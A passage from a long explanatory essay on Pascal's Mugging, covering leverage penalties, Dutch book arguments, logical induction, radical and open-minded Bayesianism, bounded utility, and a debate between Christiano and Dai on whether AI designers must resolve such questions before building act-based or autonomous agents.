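N cancels, and the condition becomes r/f > 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If Mennen's hypothesis takes 60 more bits to describe, r/f is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the agent should refuse. If only one fraudster in a billion could fake a torn sky, the threshold for paying someone who tears the sky open falls to 5 × 10⁻²⁶, so the agent should pay. The agent therefore needs no leverage penalty in its prior to ignore a stranger's story and still respond to real evidence. One commenter drew the same contrast, and Mennen replied that the objection looked right.

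In a follow-up, Mennen accepts the comparison but denies that it settles the matter. If there are N² copies of you, and honest Matrix Lords approach N of them, each with power over N others, then paying saves about N² lives, far more than the fraudsters could take from N copies. A defender of the penalty can answer with a world that has N² copies and only fraudsters. Mennen can reply with N³ copies, N² of whom meet a real Matrix Lord, and so on indefinitely. Mennen compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds up to 0 or 1. The series has no sum, but grouping the terms in different ways can make either answer look right.

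The follow-up also discusses which rule of self-location fits the choice of a policy. Suppose a coin flip determines whether one person or two exist, and everyone may bet on the outcome. Someone who cares about the total winnings should accept odds of up to 2 to 1 that there are two people, because two bets pay off in that case. The self-indication assumption gives the same odds. But if the expected number of people is infinite, calculating the chance that a mugger is honest under this assumption means dividing one infinite number by another, which is undefined.

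The argument shows that an agent whose values grow in proportion to the number of lives has no well-defined answer. Mennen concluded that we should give up such values, not that you should pay. The objection Mennen first accepted is still useful for a single pair of worlds of equal size, but it can't set the priors for all worlds together.

### If vast stakes are possible at all

The same comparison reappeared in 2022, after the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published proofs that unbounded utilities conflict with simple principles of rational choice. In the comments, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a leverage penalty as a possible way to avoid the conflict. He asked how anyone would learn that 3↑↑↑3 happy people might depend on their choice.

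Christiano answered that we would learn it the same way we might learn that 10¹⁰⁰ future people depend on us, and he saw no reason for the process to stop working at larger numbers. He also argued that if one pivotal decision can affect 3↑↑↑3 people, there can just as well be 3↑↑↑3 people in ordinary situations, making similar decisions and "eating 3^^^3 sandwiches", so ordinary decisions would have vast stakes too. A large universe would also contain many people who wrongly believe they are at the pivotal moment, and the total loss from their needless sacrifices could be as large as the value of the moment itself. Christiano inferred that the agent should prioritize a supposed pivotal moment only if it has normal evidence that the moment is real. He said this conclusion needs much weaker assumptions than a leverage penalty does.

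This reply reduces the mugger's advantage without making vast influence unbelievable. Soares agreed about the sandwiches and said he was not particularly enthusiastic about artificial leverage penalties either. But the reply depends on comparing finite totals, and Christiano stressed that such arguments fail if utilities are unbounded, for the reason Mennen's series illustrates.

Christiano also objected to the penalty as a claim about the world. Some universes with 3↑↑↑3 inhabitants seemed to him only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than our own. He had heard people argue that we should be confident the universe is gigantic, but never that we should be perfectly confident it isn't. His objection applies to a prior that rules out large universes altogether, whereas Hanson's original argument rules out only a special position within them. Under the first rule in the table above, though, the two are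 hard to distinguish.

### Doubt about the assumptions

Shulman thought the trouble with labels and pigs was one case of a more general problem. The leverage penalty provides almost infinite certainty if its assumptions are true, so the agent has to ask whether it is that certain of the assumptions. He cited *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg. The paper makes the point raised earlier about the Large Hadron Collider, that a tiny probability is a poor guide to a risk if the argument behind it is much more likely to be wrong.

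Let A stand for everything the leverage penalty assumes, including that pigs count in the draw, that few people share responsibility for an event, and that a missing label can't restore what the penalty took away. Let ε be the probability that A is false, and H the claim that N lives depend on you. Then

P(H) = P(A) × P(H | A) + ε × P(H | not-A) ≥ ε × P(H | not-A)

The first term may be as small as 1/N, but the second does not shrink as N grows. If only a complexity penalty remains when A is false, P(H) is at least about ε × 2⁻ᴷ, so the prior for a story with a short description can't fall far below ε.

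The 1% doubt about Hanson's argument in the earlier example was one such ε. With that doubt, enough evidence could convince the Muggle, but the mugger could also get paid without providing any evidence.

Greater confidence in the assumptions does not solve the mugging problem. If the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives and his story takes 60 bits to describe, the probability ε that the assumptions are wrong would have to be about 10^(18 − 10¹⁰⁰) to bring the expected number of lives saved down to one. Nobody can be that sure of a philosophical argument about who they might have been, especially one with several known counterexamples.

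Yudkowsky's point about lottery tickets, that probabilities must not add up to more than 1, does not remove this floor, because a complexity penalty divides ε among all the stories that depend on A being false. Mennen made a similar point about the number of hypotheses. Yudkowsky estimated that a person could never consider as many as 10^(10²⁶) hypotheses, so making their probabilities add up to 1 can't require any of them to be below 10^(−10²⁶). Mennen proposed this figure as a minimum for any empirical claim and called it a "strong Cromwell's rule", after the statistical maxim that nothing logically possible should have a probability of zero. Even this minimum is far too high to stop a mugger who offers a googolplex lives.

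## Theories of belief change for limited reasoners, 2016 to 2026

An agent that assigns a fixed probability to the leverage penalty being wrong will pay a mugger who has shown it no evidence. Yudkowsky proposed the super-update to avoid this but never specified its rule. Other researchers have since developed theories in which beliefs can change without following Bayes' rule. A theory that justified the super-update would have to let the agent refuse before the mugger opens the sky and believe the mugger afterwards. It would also have to block the mugger's method of imaginary updates, which uses the later belief to argue that the agent should already pay.

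### A guaranteed loss of two cents

The usual case against breaking Bayes' rule is a betting argument associated with the philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller. It concerns an agent whose probabilities are consistent at every moment but who plans to change them in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a small example. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.)

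The agent gives a claim T a probability of 1/5. If T is true, she thinks another claim, S, has a probability of 1/2. She is about to find out whether T is true. Bayes' rule tells her to give S a probability of 1/2 if it is, but she knows that she will go to 6/10. A bookmaker who also knows this offers her three bets, each at a price she considers fair:

1. She pays 2 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if T is true.
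2. She accepts 50 cents and promises to pay a dollar if S is true. The bet is off if T is false.
3. If T turns out to be true, she pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if S is true.

| | T is false | T and S are true | T is true, S is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −2 cents | +8 cents | +8 cents |
| Bet 2 | 0 | −50 cents | +50 cents |
| Bet 3 | 0 | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Total | −2 cents | −2 cents | −2 cents |

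If T is true, she sells a bet on S for 50 cents and buys it back for 60, so she loses 10 cents on the two trades whether or not S is true. The first bet makes her overall loss the same whether or not T is true. That loss is the probability of T multiplied by the gap between the two prices, or 1/5 × 10 cents = 2 cents.

The same bets work against someone who plans a super-update. Let T be the claim that the sky will split, with a probability of one in a billion, and S the claim that the mugger's offer is honest. By Bayes' rule, an agent with a leverage penalty should still give S a probability of almost zero after the sky splits. If it plans to go to 1% instead, its guaranteed loss for each dollar staked on S is

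10⁻⁹ × 0.01 = 10⁻¹¹ dollars

The mugger also arrived at 10⁻¹¹, arguing that the agent must already give his offer at least that probability. He and the bookmaker exploit the same inconsistency. The bookmaker would have to bet a hundred billion dollars to make one dollar from it, but the mugger multiplies it by a googolplex lives.

The bookmaker has to know which way the agent will break the rule. If the woman in the example moved to 40% instead of 60%, the same three bets would earn her 18 cents whenever T was true. An agent that has no idea how it will react to a miracle is therefore safe from this scheme, and the vagueness of Yudkowsky's proposal helps him here. But he did predict that the torn sky would make him take the mugger more seriously, which is almost all a bookmaker needs to know. His best defence would be to anticipate the third bet and refuse the first two.

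Some philosophers doubt that such betting arguments show anything about rationality. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* points out that a similar argument supports the Reflection Principle, which tells you to adopt now the opinions you expect to hold later. That principle has convincing counterexamples. For example, expecting to take a drug that would persuade you that you can fly is no reason to believe it now. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate the betting arguments we should accept from those we can ignore. The paper rejects her test because it demands too much coherence and misjudges some cases of self-doubt.

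The philosopher Gallow argues that the betting arguments for Bayes' rule are invalid. He finds that their premise, that a sure loss proves irrationality, conflicts with the view that rational changes of belief depend only on prior beliefs and new evidence.

Even if the argument is sound, it can't tell the agent whether to change its present beliefs or its plan.

### Learning by thinking

Philosophers were trying to relax the assumption of logical omniscience long before Pascal's Mugging. In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested that a statement should count as possible for a person until that person knows it is false, even if it contradicts something else they believe. He also noticed that the ordinary rules of probability govern beliefs only at a single moment. Someone can follow them today and tomorrow without having used Bayes' rule to update in between, so Bayes' rule needs its own argument.

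The statistician I. J. Good wrote about probabilities that change through thought alone, which he first called "evolving" and later "dynamic" probabilities. Computer chess was one of his examples. A program that searches further ahead can change its estimate of who will win without getting any new information about the position.

Hacking and Good would both let Yudkowsky's mathematician raise the probability of a theorem after seeing a lemma, but neither gave a general method for deciding by how much. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Soares, published such a method, called logical induction.

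### A market in theorems

Logical induction simulates a market. Every statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. Each day a theorem prover outputs what it has proved so far, and a growing number of trading programs buy and sell shares. The algorithm sets prices so that no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

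Prices in this market can move without any outside news. A claim that some distant digit of pi is 7 should trade at about ten cents until a program works out the digit. If someone adds observations to the list of proved statements, the market can also price a claim about a mugger.

Suppose the market's price for the mugger's story sinks towards zero. A trader can buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader never spends more than a dollar, but the number of shares grows without limit, and each could still pay a dollar as long as nothing has ruled the story out. Prices that allowed this would break the market's defining condition, so the price of any claim that nothing refutes must settle above zero.

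Garrabrant and his colleagues proved a more exact limit. In the long run, the price of such a claim is at least

C × 2⁻ᴷ

where K is the length in bits of the claim's shortest description and C is a positive constant that is the same for every claim. This is a complexity penalty, and the number of lives at stake does not enter into it. A mature logical inductor can't hold a 1/N prior against every offer, because some enormous values of N have very short descriptions. It is therefore not a Muggle, but like any agent with only a complexity penalty, it will pay a mugger who offers no evidence.

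The guarantee applies only in the long run, and nobody knows how long that is. Early on, the market might price the mugger's story at 1/N and then raise the price to one cent when the sky splits. The theory allows this, since no trader can make unlimited profits from a single jump. If such jumps kept happening, traders could buy implausible stories for almost nothing and sell them after each miracle, and the market would have to raise its early prices to stop them.

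Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, in the long run, a logical inductor's current price for a claim agrees with the price it expects to give that claim later. A mature logical inductor therefore follows the method of imaginary updates. If it expects that seeing a hole in the sky would convince it that the mugger's offer is real, it already gives the offer a corresponding probability. A super-update can occur only as an error that the inductor has not yet had time to correct, and it may never get enough practice with events as rare as a hole in the sky.

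### Evidence by candlelight

In August 2020 Abram Demski published an essay that linked to *Pascal's Muggle* and questioned Bayes' rule more directly, defending radical probabilism, a view the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had developed decades earlier. According to LessWrong's reference entry on radical probabilism, the view differs from other kinds of Bayesianism mainly in rejecting the strong connection between conditional probabilities and updates.

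In Jeffrey's best-known example, someone sees a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes fairly sure that it is green, though it might be blue. Bayes' rule needs a statement that the person has learned with certainty, and there may be no such statement. "The cloth is green" is too strong, and "the cloth looked green" leaves out much of what they saw. Jeffrey let the experience set new probabilities for the colours, then averaged the old conditional probabilities using the new ones as weights.

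Applied to the alley, with E for the splitting of the sky and H for the mugger's honesty, Jeffrey's rule gives

new P(H) = new P(E) × P(H | E) + new P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

Suppose the passer-by is 90% sure that the sky has really split. The old value of P(H | E) is at most about 10⁹/N, and P(H | not-E) is lower still. The new probability of H is a weighted average of the two, so it is lower than it would be if the passer-by were certain of E, and the passer-by remains a Muggle.

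Radical probabilism goes further than this rule because it also lets the conditional probabilities change. The passer-by can look up at the sky and raise their probability directly from 10⁹/N to 1%. A Bayesian can redescribe the jump as an ordinary update on "virtual evidence", a likelihood ratio that doesn't belong to any particular observation and would here be about N/10¹¹. Any change of probability can be described this way unless it starts from exactly zero.

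The theory permits the super-update, but it also permits many other changes in belief. Someone who has taken LSD and becomes certain that a lamp post is God can describe that change in the same way, because the virtual evidence records only how far a belief has moved and not the reason it moved.

Demski limits which changes of mind are acceptable, and in one respect his standard is stricter than Bayes' rule. He wants an agent's beliefs to converge and to be well calibrated, and an agent that always follows Bayes' rule may fail at both. Suppose a coin lands heads once, then tails 5 times, heads 25 times, tails 125 times, and so on. An agent that considers only coins with a fixed bias will keep switching between thinking the coin favours tails and thinking it favours heads. At the end of each run, it will put the bias at about five to one in the latest direction. It will do this forever without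 making an arithmetic error. A person watching the coin would notice the long runs and stop assuming that each flip is independent of the last.

The coin is a good example of evidence that should make someone question their assumptions instead of updating within them, as Yudkowsky wanted to do if the mugger tore open the sky. But the coin keeps providing data, so anyone who abandons the old assumption can soon find out whether the new one works better. The passer-by sees one miracle and must decide immediately whether to hand over the five dollars. Convergence and calibration are properties of long records, so they help little with a single decision.

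Radical probabilists also keep the requirement that today's probability equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have tomorrow, as long as you expect to change your mind for good reasons. This lets the mugger repeat his calculation without mentioning conditional probabilities or Bayes' rule. He only has to ask the passer-by to predict their own opinion, as Yudkowsky did.

### A reserve for the unimagined

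A limited reasoner also can't list every hypothesis in advance. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) proposes "open-minded Bayesianism" to deal with this. The title refers to a familiar difficulty with evidence that was known before the theory it supports. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than fifty years. Physicists rightly counted this in the theory's favour, but that is hard to justify with Bayes' rule, because nobody had a probability for general relativity when astronomers made the observations, and everyone was already certain of the observations by the time Einstein had his theory.

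An open-minded Bayesian reserves some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, that the truth is something nobody has thought of yet. When someone proposes a new theory, the Bayesian gives it part of that reserve. Suppose an agent gives theory A 60%, theory B 30% and the catch-all 10%. Someone proposes theory C, and the agent moves 4% to it from the catch-all, leaving 6% in reserve. A is still twice as probable as B. If the evidence everyone already has is a hundred times as likely under C as under A or B, then C ends up with about 82% of the probability the three theories share.

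A theory the agent had not thought of can go from having no probability of its own to being the favourite, which looks promising for the super-update. But this doesn't work for the mugger's original story, because he described his offer before the sky opened, so the agent had already thought of it. The rule for adding a theory preserves the ratios between the older ones, so if the agent thought an honest offer N times less likely than a dishonest one, it still does after a third possibility is added. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a similar rule in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can bear on how the old ones compare, and in that case the ratios should change. Their objection allows the agent to reconsider the honest offer, but it doesn't determine the new ratio.

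The mugger might do better by offering an explanation that the passer-by has never considered, perhaps that the physics of the mugger's world makes the leverage penalty inapplicable. If the passer-by takes one billionth from the reserve for this new hypothesis, and the torn sky favours it by a billion to one, the hypothesis then has even odds. The passer-by has refused before the miracle and believed after it without breaking the rules. No other theory comes as close to what Yudkowsky described. It also fits his promise to listen carefully to the mugger's explanation, though it fits less well with his handing over the money before he has heard one.

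The mugger can make up his explanation after seeing what has happened in the sky, and this creates a problem for the 2016 proposal. Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, show that the proposal loses an advantage of ordinary Bayesian learning. An ordinary Bayesian who includes the true hypothesis from the start will eventually make nearly the same predictions as that hypothesis. An open-minded Bayesian may not, because someone can keep proposing false hypotheses that fit all the data so far. Each new hypothesis gets credit for fitting the past data, then fails and is replaced by another.

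Sterkenburg and De Heide repair this by denying new hypotheses any credit for old evidence. A new hypothesis must give past observations the same probability that the agent gave them. The torn sky then has a likelihood ratio of one, so the mugger's explanation stays at one in a billion until it predicts something new. If he announces that Jupiter will move tonight, which the agent still gives one chance in a billion, and Jupiter moves, the explanation reaches even odds. This seems a sensible way to treat a stranger who can explain anything after the fact, but it also denies general relativity full credit for explaining Mercury's orbit.

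A dishonest Matrix Lord can also move Jupiter, so the agent has to divide its reserved probability between an honest version of the new explanation and a dishonest one. If it gives the honest version only 1/N of what it gives the dishonest one, it is a Muggle again. If it divides the probability by complexity, the honest version gets a non-negligible share and the offer's expected value becomes enormous. Open-minded Bayesianism has no rule for this division, which was the subject of the dispute over the leverage penalty.

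The reserve partly answers the imaginary update. The agent cannot imagine a particular explanation it has not thought of, but it can still ask how likely it is that some explanation will convince it. The mugger can then multiply whatever probability the agent gives by the promised payoff. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe the catch-all with sets of probabilities, and an agent could go further by refusing to settle on a single number for the reserve itself.

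Declining to choose a prior would block the mugger's calculation, but the agent would still need a rule for deciding what to do with its five dollars. Suppose it will say only that the chance of an unknown reason to trust him is between zero and one in a million. The expected number of lives saved is then between zero and a millionth of a googolplex. The agent will keep its money if it follows a cautious rule based only on the low end of that range, but it will pay if its rule uses the high end.

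### Do AI designers have to settle this first?

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky proposed the two penalties and the super-update for use in an AI, and called the problem "semi-open". Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, objected that the problem would be wide open even if the proposal was correct, because designers would still need arguments good enough to justify building it into an AI. Dai added that some researchers found at least as plausible the rival view that everything in the multiverse exists and how much we care about each part is a matter of preference. Yudkowsky agreed and changed his description to "wide-open".

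Christiano later replied that designers might not need an answer. He favoured what he called act-based agents, which choose each action according to what their human overseers would want or approve of, rather than pursuing a grand goal of their own. Such an agent could have a mistaken prior for a while and still leave people to correct it. He accepted that understanding the trade-off would matter when a choice involved a small chance of a very large payoff, but only once somebody actually faced such a choice. If an act-based agent met the mugger, its overseers would presumably tell it to keep the five dollars, relying on the same unexplained judgement that makes almost everyone refuse.

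Dai agreed that act-based agents would need fewer philosophical problems solved with high confidence, but expected them to lose out to fully autonomous AIs. Depending on people might make them slower, less creative or weaker in war. Dai preferred to aim for an AI that could correct its own philosophical errors as people do, but admitted that this was also unlikely to work. Ideally, its designers would first understand how people reason about philosophy. If time ran short, they might have to teach the AI from examples.

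Christiano thought the overhead of human oversight could be under 1%, and that people could tolerate it. He also expected plenty of time. His best guess was that humanity would do the equivalent of many centuries of its present thinking before it needed to get any of these questions right. He put the combined effect of such issues over the next few hundred years of subjective time at perhaps 5%, but called the estimate unstable.

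Dai asked how Christiano could know that the costs were small. He suggested that philosophical mistakes about how much to care for strangers and future people might already have contributed to the nuclear build-up, and that new technology might let one group change the future of the universe according to its own mistaken values. Christiano answered that philosophical error played a relatively small part in such dangers, and that peace and stability would do far more to reduce the nuclear risk. He saw a stronger case for worrying that people would build AI systems without knowing how to make the systems do what people wanted, but thought this problem could be considered separately.

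Dai has since expressed alarm at how AI companies handle philosophical questions. Dai suggests they may be reluctant to involve professional philosophers because of the record of bioethics, such as the ban on human challenge trials during the COVID pandemic. In Dai's view, that would be a reason to warn loudly that civilisation is far from ready for advanced AI, and would not entitle the companies to rely on their own philosophical beliefs.

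## Bounded value and policy choice as alternatives, 2017 to 2026

In December 2017, two days apart, Mennen and Mowshowitz proposed different solutions that don't use a leverage penalty. In both, the agent assigns an ordinary small probability, such as 10⁻¹⁵, to the mugger's offer being honest, and uses Bayes' rule to raise it when the sky splits. Mennen changes how the agent measures value, so that no number of lives can be worth more than a fixed amount. Mowshowitz has the agent choose a policy for dealing with muggers instead of a single act. Both want an agent that refuses the offer when there is no evidence for it but pays after the sky splits.

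### Mennen's case against linear value

Most calculations of the mugger's offer assume that saving N lives is N times as good as saving one. Mennen calls the general form of this assumption the Linear Utility Hypothesis. Under it, the value of one more life or experience doesn't depend on what else exists, so n copies of an inhabited planet are worth n times as much as one. Yudkowsky needed this assumption to infer from his refusal to pay that he gave the offer a probability of about 1 in 3↑↑↑3. If 3↑↑↑3 lives are worth much less than 3↑↑↑3 times one life, he could refuse without giving the offer so small a probability.

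Mennen accepts that linear value is often a good approximation. Someone who cares about birds should usually pay about ten times as much to save 20,000 as to save 2,000, because both are tiny fractions of all birds, and a short piece of a smooth value curve is nearly straight. But the mugger's offer spans too much of the curve for the approximation to hold.

To show that linear value fails there, Mennen describes a choice with no strange probabilities in it. Humanity can be certain of growing into a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ people with long and happy lives. Or it can accept a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² such people and a 90% chance of going extinct immediately. The gamble has the higher expected population:

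0.1 × 10¹⁰² = 10¹⁰¹

That is ten times the figure for the certain option, yet Mennen expects almost everyone to think the gamble is crazy. The usual reasons for doubting a mugger don't apply, because nobody disputes the odds.

One commenter, who was tentatively willing to take the gamble, replied that people can't picture these numbers and react as if they were 100 and 102. Mennen agreed that failing to respond to scale is usually a mistake, but could not accept a 90% chance of losing everything for a hundredfold gain.

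In Mennen's second example, you can live normally for n more years, or live one more year and then repeat it n times, losing your memory of it each time. If the value of a life were the sum of the values of its moments, repeating any better-than-average year would be an improvement. Mennen expects nearly everyone to choose the normal life, because people care about how their experiences fit together.

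These examples count against linear value, but they don't show that value has a ceiling. An agent that valued a population by its logarithm would score the certain civilisation at 100 and the gamble at about 10, so it would also refuse to gamble. The mugger could still defeat this agent, because 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion levels high, and taking its logarithm removes only about one level.

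Mennen uses the mugging as evidence that utility is bounded. If an agent's utility has no upper limit, then for any price and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make it pay. Someone who would refuse the mugger's unsupported offer, however large the number, must therefore have bounded utility. Mennen sees the same attitude in Yudkowsky's nervousness about paying for a 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives, since an agent that valued lives linearly would have no reason to hesitate.

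The inference works only if people refuse because of their values, not because they find the offer too improbable. Mennen therefore tries to show that nobody has a leverage prior. Suppose the mugger opens the sky and adds that if his offer is honest, some other unlikely claim, X, is also true. Later a third party offers you a bet on X. Mennen thinks you would take the bet at good enough odds. An agent with a leverage prior would ignore what the mugger said about X, because it is certain that his offer is dishonest. The test is suggestive but not decisive, since you might think that even a lying mugger with such powers knows something about X.

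### A ceiling worth ten billion lives

A simple formula shows how a ceiling works. Let the value of saving N lives be

V(N) = N / (N + 10¹⁰)

The first life is worth about 10⁻¹⁰. Value rises almost linearly until the number of lives is in the billions, reaches one half at ten billion, and approaches 1 without reaching it. No offer can therefore be worth more than about ten billion times as much as one life.

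Suppose five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life, or 10⁻¹³ on this scale. If the mugger offers a googolplex lives, V(N) is almost exactly 1, so the agent should pay only if the probability that he is honest is above 10⁻¹³.

Mennen gives an example of how someone might arrive at a prior. You imagine seeing the torn sky, decide that you would then give the mugger one chance in 1,000 of being honest, and put the chance of ever seeing such a sky at 10⁻¹². These figures imply a prior of about 10⁻¹⁵ that the mugger is honest. This is the mugger's method of imaginary updates, and a bounded agent can accept it because 10⁻¹⁵ is a hundred times too small to justify paying five dollars. If the sky does open, even evidence of a billion to one raises the probability to 10⁻⁶, and the agent pays.

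| | Probability that the offer is honest | What the offer is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sky opens | 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 cents |
| After evidence of 10⁹ to 1 | 10⁻⁶ | about 50 million dollars |

The mugger gains practically nothing by raising his offer to 3↑↑↑3 lives, since V(N) is already almost exactly 1 at a googolplex. The agent is not a Muggle either, because its prior doesn't shrink as N grows. 50 bits of evidence would bring the offer to even odds. The agent can also accept the dark-energy equations in the laboratory, because the number of lives that depend on them doesn't make them less probable.

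The agent still has some of the leverage agent's weaknesses. It values the bare offer at five cents, so it will pay a mugger who lowers the demand to a penny. After the sky opens, the mugger could demand the equivalent of 10,000 lives.

The result also depends on the agent's prior. With evidence that favors the mugger's story by a billion to one, the agent refuses at first and pays later only if its prior is between 10⁻²² and 10⁻¹³. If the story takes 100 bits to describe, a complexity penalty sets the prior at about 10⁻³⁰, and the agent still refuses after seeing the sky split, until it gets stronger evidence. If the agent gives the sky a one-in-a-billion chance of splitting and would be 1% confident in the story after seeing it split, its prior is already 10⁻¹¹, and it pays at once.

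### Where the ceiling goes

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* objected that the bounds are arbitrary and that the mugging works again if they are wide enough. The second point follows from the formula, since the agent pays once the probability of an honest offer passes 10⁻³/C, where C is the number of single lives that the ceiling is worth.

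| Ceiling, in lives | Probability needed to pay | Bare offer (10⁻¹⁵) | After the sky opens (10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | Refuses | Refuses |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ | Refuses | Pays |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻²³ | Pays | Pays |
| 10⁸⁰ | 10⁻⁸³ | Pays | Pays |

With these probabilities, the agent refuses first and pays later only if the ceiling is between a thousand and a trillion lives. Such a ceiling is far too low for someone who hopes, as Yudkowsky does, that 10⁸⁰ centuries of life will follow ours. Under the ten-billion ceiling, if a population fell from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁹, the 90 quintillion deaths would count about as much as the first nine lives on the scale. Philosophers have also objected that bounded views are too cautious about large gains. Mennen's gamble doesn't help to place the ceiling, because with a formula of this kind an agent would turn it down under any ceiling below about 10¹⁰¹ lives.

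*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a more recent defence of bounded utility, met the same difficulty. A commenter argued that a ceiling at a practical level looks like a failure to care about large numbers, and that one high enough to need up-arrow notation is in practice the same as no ceiling. The essay's author replied that the ceiling should be above anything they hope humanity will achieve if advanced AI goes well, but not wildly above it. If those hopes include filling the galaxies, a ceiling that high would not stop an agent with a prior of 10⁻¹⁵ from paying at once. The author did not claim the idea was useful for everyday decisions.

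The essay's main evidence is introspective. When its author tries to imagine a perfect world, each further improvement matters less, as if the value of the world were approaching a maximum. Someone who cared only about the number of paper clips would never experience this, because one more paper clip would always be as good as the last. The commenter who had questioned the ceiling's level also found the idea of a maximum bleak. As people approached it, they would care less and less about each new thing, until they reached what the commenter called "utility death".

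Some people have looked for a principle that would set the ceiling. A commenter under *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out that a human brain has only about 10¹⁰ neurons, so most of 3↑↑↑3 human lives must be duplicates of one another. If each neuron is either on or off, there are about 10^(3 × 10⁹) possible brain states. An agent that gives no weight to exact duplicates therefore has a ceiling on how much it can value human life.

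Mennen also thinks copies count for less. Suppose you can save either Alice or Bob, and you learn that a copy of Alice is on her way to a distant planet. Mennen would treat this as a reason to save Bob, who has no copy. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 against ignoring duplicates altogether. In an infinite universe, an exact copy of any torture victim is almost certainly suffering somewhere else, so if duplicates didn't count, torturing the victim here would make nothing worse. Even if duplicates don't count, the ceiling is still far too high to stop the mugger, because an agent with a prior of 10⁻¹⁵ would pay for a chance to save 10^(3 × 10⁹) different people.

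Mennen's follow-up, *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, considers a ceiling on value based on Yudkowsky's "magical reality fluid". If everything that exists shares a fixed total of reality, and value is proportional to that share, total value is bounded. An agent that thinks its own share is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ believes that the rest of reality can matter at most 10¹⁰⁰ times as much as the agent does. A mugger who claims power over 3↑↑↑3 times the agent's share therefore implies that the agent is much less real than it thought. Mennen's agent refuses to pay if it gives this claim a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

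Mennen sees no strong reason to believe that reality comes in shares. If the shares only express a preference, the agent would have to care more about an experience in one place than about the same experience elsewhere, with no real difference between them. A limit of 10¹⁰⁰ also does not stop an agent from paying if it gives the mugger's claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁵.

The ceiling's effect can also depend on who else exists. The worked example counts only the people the mugger offers to save. Suppose instead that the same formula applies to everyone in the universe, and 10³⁰ people already live in distant galaxies. One extra life then adds only about 10⁻⁵⁰ to total value, while the mugger can add at most about 10⁻²⁰. His offer is worth up to 10³⁰ times as much as one extra life, rather than 10¹⁰ times, and the probability needed to justify paying falls to 10⁻³³. An agent with a prior of 10⁻¹⁵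 would therefore pay, though it would refuse if those galaxies were empty.

### Are preferences up for grabs?

Adopting a ceiling on utility just because it makes the calculation come out right would be as arbitrary as adopting a leverage penalty for that reason. According to a commenter under *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky reasons that preferences are not "up for grabs", so utility has to be unbounded, and that because expected utilities then fail to converge, the probabilities have to change. The commenter objected to adjusting probabilities for such a reason and thought it better to correct a utility function that leads to the wrong actions, since it only has to reflect what someone prefers. On this view, a ceiling is legitimate only if it describes what the agent cares about, and Mennen's examples are meant to show that it describes what most people care about.

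Others argue that consistency requires a ceiling on utility, regardless of what people feel. One commenter on Mennen's post cited a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives both probabilities and utilities from rules for rational preference and always produces bounded utilities. The better-known theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern permits unbounded utilities, but guarantees that they describe an agent's preferences only for gambles with finitely many possible outcomes.

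*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies on a betting argument by the philosopher Vann McGee. In a version with coin flips, someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails and offers the agent an endless series of bets on when that will happen, with stakes in units of utility. The agent wins the first bet if tails comes on the first flip. Each later bet takes away slightly more than the agent won on the previous one, but offers a larger prize if tails comes one flip later.

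| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Flip 2 | −1 | +12 | −13 | 0 | −2 |
| Flip 3 | −1 | 0 | +34 | −35 | −2 |

Each bet has an expected value of +1. The second, for example, has a one in two chance of losing 4 and a one in four chance of winning 12. An agent with unbounded utility therefore has a reason to accept every bet, but is certain to lose if it accepts them all. An agent with bounded utility avoids this loss because the prizes eventually exceed its maximum utility.

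McGee conceded that nobody could ever place infinitely many bets, but he thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices. The commenter who warned of "utility death" compared the argument to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …. Like the series in Mennen's follow-up, it gives different answers when its terms are grouped differently. Mathematicians accept that some series have no sum, and they don't conclude from this that there is a largest whole number.

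Another commenter suggested keeping unbounded utility but requiring expected utilities to be finite. If each planet is worth one unit, and a universe with exactly n planets has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, the expected value is two units, although the number of planets has no limit. The essay's author objected that this needs a strange prior that penalises large numbers. Without a ceiling on utility, the agent again has to choose its prior to keep expected utilities finite.

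In a dialogue that a commenter posted under *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger replies to people who say they value his 3↑↑↑3 lives less than he thinks. He asks whether the chance that they should value those lives as highly as he thinks is really as low as 1 in 3↑↑↑3. Someone who is 99% sure that value has a ceiling still gives a 1% chance that it grows linearly with the number of lives, and 1% of 3↑↑↑3 is enormous. A comment under *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* suggests that a unit of value in a theory with a ceiling may not be the same kind of thing as a unit in a theory without one, in which case there is no common scale for adding them together. That would block the mugger's calculation, but the agent would still need a way to decide when the two theories disagree.

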